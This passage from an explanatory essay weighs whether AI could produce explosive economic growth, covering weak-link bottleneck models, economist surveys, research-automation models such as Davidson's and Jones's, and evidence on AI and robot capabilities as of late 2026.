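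Besiroglu answered that a richer economy could afford to run many experiments at once, launching tens or hundreds of rockets instead of testing one design a year. AI could also design better experiments and replace some of them with simulations. Clancy found these replies speculative, though his own list doesn't show how long each delay would last. Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65 percent if AI automated the vast majority of human tasks, while Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent.

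Erdil and Besiroglu tried to quantify such objections in their review of nine counterarguments. They concluded that none decisively rules out explosive growth and that many are too vague to show how much growth they would allow. They took regulation seriously, but thought that holding AI back would probably require lasting global cooperation while the cost of training it kept falling. They were also unsure to what extent scarce inputs such as land and energy would limit output. They estimated about a 50 percent chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century.

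They calculate that if machines did all the work, the feedback loop would keep growth accelerating even if scarcity meant that doubling the number of machines raised output by only 60 percent. The calculation uses an estimate of how quickly ideas become harder to find, and it assumes that more machines can always make up for scarce inputs to the same degree. If those inputs are weak links, each doubling of machines will raise output by less than the one before.

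Critics of Jones and Tonetti mostly object to how slowly their model lets machines take over. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that research in the model improves all machines together, whereas companies would have strong reasons to work on the bottlenecks first. AI in the model also can't speed up its own improvement separately from other technology. Coey would add digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment. The model already lets machines fully replace people in automated tasks, so digital workers would matter only if they could do tasks the model still leaves to people. Coey acknowledges that suggesting such changes is much easier than modeling them.

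The blog Bayesian Investor attributes nearly all of the disagreement to when robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person. It forecasts such robots by around 2030 and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, while Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario implies the robots will arrive in the 2040s or later. The blog adds that the elasticity stops mattering once no weak link is human. That is right about labor, but energy or land could then become the weak link. Another fair complaint is that the data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI.

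A newer model gives the critics some theoretical support. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reports that Davidson and colleagues found this year that growth could accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The two sides' models largely agree on this point, but the sides disagree about the speed of automation.

### What AI has done to output so far

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks because AI has advanced so far in writing code. In a study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

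The weak-link formula can reproduce that gap. If coding accounts for about half the cost of a release and the elasticity is 0.3, 180 percent more coding yields 30 percent more releases. The other half would be work such as deciding what to build and testing it. But coding activity is an imperfect measure of useful code, and firms may still be learning how to use the extra output. The result shows a current bottleneck, but not how long it will last.

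Estimates for the whole economy are much smaller. Jones and Tonetti cite a forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his assumptions and estimated 0.7 points.

### Autor's middle scenario

Autor describes a future between these small gains and an explosion. In that future, AI makes health care and education more productive. People still do much of the work in these industries, so improvements there could relieve some of the economy's most important bottlenecks.

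In radiology, AI and people already work together. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. Charles Jones notes in slides from February 2026 that there are now more radiologists, and they earn more. He explains that radiologists do more than read scans, so a machine that reads scans can make the rest of their work more valuable.

The formula gives a rough idea of how much Autor's scenario could add to output. Suppose health care and education make up a quarter of the economy and AI doubles what they produce with the same staff and equipment. Total output would rise by 10 percent at an elasticity of 0.3 and by 14 percent at 0.5, far more than free software would add. If the doubling took 20 years, it would raise annual growth by about half a percentage point or slightly more.

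## How much work AI would have to do, and how much it can do now

Matthews concludes that the two sides differ mainly over whether human-level AI is coming, and that such AI is "very likely" to bring explosive growth. The people he drew on were less sure. Davidson put the chance of an explosion, given human-level AI, at only "more than a third", though his appendix implies about two thirds. Besiroglu and Clancy gave very different odds of explosive growth even when both assumed that AI would automate the vast majority of human tasks, so they disagreed about the economy as well as about AI.

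### What economists expect if AI advances quickly

A much larger group has since answered a similar question. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Open Philanthropy paid for the survey, and Trammell co-wrote the paper.

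Respondents considered three levels of AI progress by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and is as cheap and reliable as people are today. Research that took years takes months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. Economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance on average. They gave at least moderate progress a 61 percent chance, and the AI experts gave it 62 percent, so the two groups hardly differed about the pace of AI.

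Even assuming rapid progress, the median economist expected the American economy to grow only 3.5 percent a year by 2050, compared with 2.5 percent otherwise. No group's median forecast came near 30 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gives the economists' 80 percent range in the rapid scenario as 1 to 7 percent. Many of the economists pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and the years it takes to build power plants and data centers.

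Karger and colleagues also found that the economists disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon such AI would arrive. That contradicts Matthews, as well as the economist Tom Cunningham, who had argued in 2025 that the disagreement was about the AI and not the economics.

The survey does not fully refute Matthews, because the rapid scenario has AI surpassing people at most tasks, whereas human-level AI can do all of them. In models with bottlenecks, the few remaining tasks can determine whether growth is modest or explosive. Depending on the question, between 11 and 21 percent of the economists also gave forecasts for the rapid scenario that were inconsistent with their overall forecasts.

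Published forecasts vary even more than the survey answers. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, a May 2026 review, found estimates that AI would add anywhere from 0.1 to 30 percent to annual growth over the next decade. The table gives examples from the review and the survey.

| Forecast | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Less than 0.1 points added to productivity growth |
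| OECD, for the countries most exposed to AI | 0.4 to 1.3 points added to labor productivity growth |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points added to productivity growth |
| Median economist in the survey, rapid scenario, 2050 | 3.5 percent in total |
| Korinek, fastest scenario | 18 percent in total |
| Highest estimate in the review | 30 points added |

These figures measure somewhat different things, and the review applies some global forecasts to the American economy. It also calls Korinek's figure 25 times Acemoglu's, which understates the gap because it compares Korinek's growth in a single year with Acemoglu's total of 0.71 percent over ten years. Korinek's annual figure is about 250 times Acemoglu's.

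AI Frontiers traces the spread in growth forecasts to three questions: which jobs AI can do, how much regulation and habit will delay its use, and whether it can automate innovation. In May, it judged that the skeptics were ahead. Fewer than 10 percent of firms in most industries used AI, according to census data, and patents per researcher had not risen. But people who expect explosive growth are mostly predicting what will happen once AI can do research by itself.

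### Whether automating research would be enough

Matthews reports Davidson's view that AI would not have to take over all work, because automating research and capital investment would be enough. Whether that is true of research depends on two numbers in a standard model of how technology improves:

growth rate of technology = c × R^λ / A^β

Here A is the level of technology, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures the returns to research effort. It is usually below one, because when there are more researchers, they get in each other's way and duplicate some work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances.

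While people do the research, R can grow only as fast as the number of researchers. If AI does it, R can grow with the economy, because a richer economy can pay for more computers. With a fixed number of workers, output rises in proportion to A, so R does too, and the growth rate of technology becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). Each advance then raises that rate if λ is larger than β, causing growth to explode, and lowers it if λ is smaller.

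The ratio λ/β determines how far technology can advance, after research effort doubles, before progress falls back to its old pace. Trammell and Korinek collected several estimates of this ratio.

| Field | λ/β | Advance supported by twice the research effort |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | about 1/3 | 26% |
| Whole economy, allowing for a decline in researchers' average ability | about 3/5 | 52% |
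| AI software | above 1 | more than 100% |
| Semiconductors | about 5 | 32-fold |

The adjusted figure for the whole economy, 3/5, may suit AI better, because research drew in less able people as it expanded, whereas a company can run any number of copies of its best model. But 3/5 is still below one. With the lower estimate of 1/3 and a population growing 1 percent a year, automating research alone would raise the long-run growth of technology only from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year.

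A temporary surge could still be large. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The computing power of those chips has been doubling every ten months.

Adding capital to the model makes an explosion easier to reach if machines can replace workers in production moderately well. With an elasticity of substitution of one, λ/β has to exceed only one minus capital's share of income, or about two thirds. The adjusted estimate of 3/5 falls just short. But today's elasticity is probably below one, in which case the ratio has to exceed one again.

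Davidson's claim looks stronger if automating capital investment means machines build more machines without human help. The stock of machines could then grow very fast, but consumers might benefit much less. Suppose robots can build robot factories, while meals, child care and other consumer goods still require people. If capital receives a third of income in consumer industries and the elasticity there is one, a 30 percent annual increase in machines raises consumption by only about 9 percent a year. With an elasticity below one, consumption eventually grows no faster than people's own productivity in those industries. Gross world product includes new machines as well as consumption, so it could grow much faster than living standards.

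Trammell and Korinek mention unpublished work by one of them on the supply chains for robots and computer equipment, which found little evidence that such a boom in machines was under way by 2025.

### Davidson's 2026 model

Davidson returned to the question in May 2026 with Korinek and two other economists. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) treats research as a network in which progress in one industry helps researchers in others. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips run more software.

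The model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, advances in one field of research speed up progress in others, as in the example of software and chips. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, and the extra output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas. A field with a low λ/β can therefore take part in an explosion if advances in fields with a high ratio help it enough.

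Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, that fully automated software research and automated 5 percent of the work in other sectors. It reached a singularity within six years, meaning a date at which the equations give infinite output, as in Roodman's model. A real economy could not reach infinite output, but growth in the model would pass 30 percent a year before that date.

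This argument depends heavily on the software estimate, which is uncertain. The computing power needed for a given AI capability has roughly halved each year, while the number of AI researchers has grown somewhat more slowly. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which Davidson wrote with Daniel Eth in 2025, concludes from such data that software could keep accelerating even with a fixed supply of chips. But it measures research effort by the number of people. AI researchers also had far more computing power each year, and if bigger experiments produced much of the progress, the true ratio of software progress to research effort is lower. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026) also names training data and computing power for experiments as possible limits.

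Another difficulty is that the data describe efficiency, the cost of running AI that can already do a task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates this from capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. If efficiency were enough, some number of first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's early GPT models. The paper calls this implausible. A software explosion would therefore probably require AI that keeps learning to do new kinds of research as well as getting cheaper to run.

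In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, the research group Forethought estimates a chance of about 50 percent that better software alone could sustain accelerating AI progress. Its estimate is 65 percent for better chip technology alone and 80 percent for producing more chips. These estimates are for progress in AI, and economic growth could respond more slowly.

The philosopher Toby Ord questions the idea of a singularity in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, August 2026), pointing out that each round of a feedback loop takes time. If developing a better AI system always took at least three months, only 24 rounds would fit into six years, and 24 finite improvements cannot add up to an infinite one. A singularity would require the time per round to shrink rapidly towards zero. Growth could still accelerate without a singularity, so Ord's argument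 does not rule out growth of 30 percent a year.

### Bottlenecks within research

Benjamin Jones (2025) applies the weak-link argument to research in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. He asks how much faster a laboratory with a fixed budget could make progress if AI took over some of its tasks. The answer depends on how many tasks AI can do, how well it does them and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

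In his main example, machines of all kinds, including microscopes and particle accelerators, already do half of research tasks and account for a third of spending, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. The table applies his formula to different degrees of further automation.

| Human research tasks that machines take over | Speed-up if machines became infinitely productive | Rise in machine productivity needed for a tenfold speed-up |
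|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times | Impossible |
| 25% | 4 times | Impossible |
| 50% | 9 times | Impossible |
| 60% | 14 times | About 100-fold |
| 80% | 56 times | About 10-fold |
| 90% | 225 times | About 6-fold |

A tenfold speed-up, which Jones uses as his test of transformative AI, is possible only if machines take over slightly more than half of the tasks people do now. Beyond that point, the machines can be much less capable if they take over more tasks. The limits are tighter if AI cannot replace laboratory equipment. If AI did half of today's machine tasks and no human ones, infinite intelligence would speed up research by only 44 percent.

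Jones bases the elasticity on an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, whose median estimate was about 0.5. That study varied the people on a team rather than the machines, so it is indirect evidence. He adds that a computer can run in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists have not become millions of times faster at understanding the economy.

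The whole economy then faces what Jones calls a "double bottleneck". Slow tasks hold back each field of research, and slow fields hold back the economy. This is a serious problem for an explosion that begins in software. In his example, automating another 5 percent of human research tasks raises the maximum speed-up only from 2.25 to about 2.5 times. Most of the acceleration would have to come from feedback between industries for 5 percent automation outside software to be enough for an explosion, as it is in Davidson's simulation.

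But Jones's calculation leaves out that feedback, in which faster progress funds more research and helps automate further tasks. He holds the research budget fixed and measures only the immediate speed-up. He still expects very large gains in fields where research is almost entirely thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design, and smaller gains where experiments take up much of the work, such as drug development and particle physics.

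### What AI could do by December 2026

In Matthews's article, Autor doubts that AI is close to human abilities. He says that "AI does not reason" and that it does not grasp object constancy, the understanding that an object remains the same thing when it moves or the view of it changes.

The first of these doubts is out of date. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). According to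 Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end. So the research was not fully automated, but nobody could produce such a proof without reasoning.

AI can also do increasingly long tasks on its own. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reports "time horizons" of up to 27 hours, meaning that a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take skilled people that long. The figure was about one hour in March 2025, and METR finds that it now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would reach a working month by about September 2027. However, the tasks are mostly in software and have answers that are easy to check, and a model that fails half the time still needs supervision.

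AI does less well at ordinary professional work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. AI would have to take over this kind of work for research to run without people.

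Autor's point about objects has held up better, at least for vision. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but only 86 percent when they had to answer correctly every time, including on slightly altered versions. Visual perception errors accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with these than with errors on text. The questions do not test object constancy specifically. They also probably exaggerate how often AI fails in everyday use, because the researchers built them from questions that models had already got wrong.

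Even if AI mastered every task people do today, new tasks could appear. Autor and colleagues showed in 2024 that new kinds of work, such as web development and data science, had partly made up for jobs lost to automation. Trammell and Korinek agree that counting only today's tasks could make full automation seem closer than it is. But they argue that people have a limited set of mental and physical abilities, and that machines with all of those abilities could do the new tasks too.

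Robots are still far from having all the physical skills they would need. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. That is impressive for a general-purpose robot, but it still failed about once in 25 attempts at one narrow job. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) tested whether general language models could control a simulated humanoid on ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

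AI is most advanced in software, judged by the scenarios that Karger and colleagues gave their respondents. In their slow scenario for 2030, AI handles half of freelance programming jobs that take a day. METR's results suggest that AI has already passed that level, at least where answers are easy to check. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people. The rapid scenario requires robots that can help in any home or factory in the world, which is much harder than packing parts at Mercedes-Benz.
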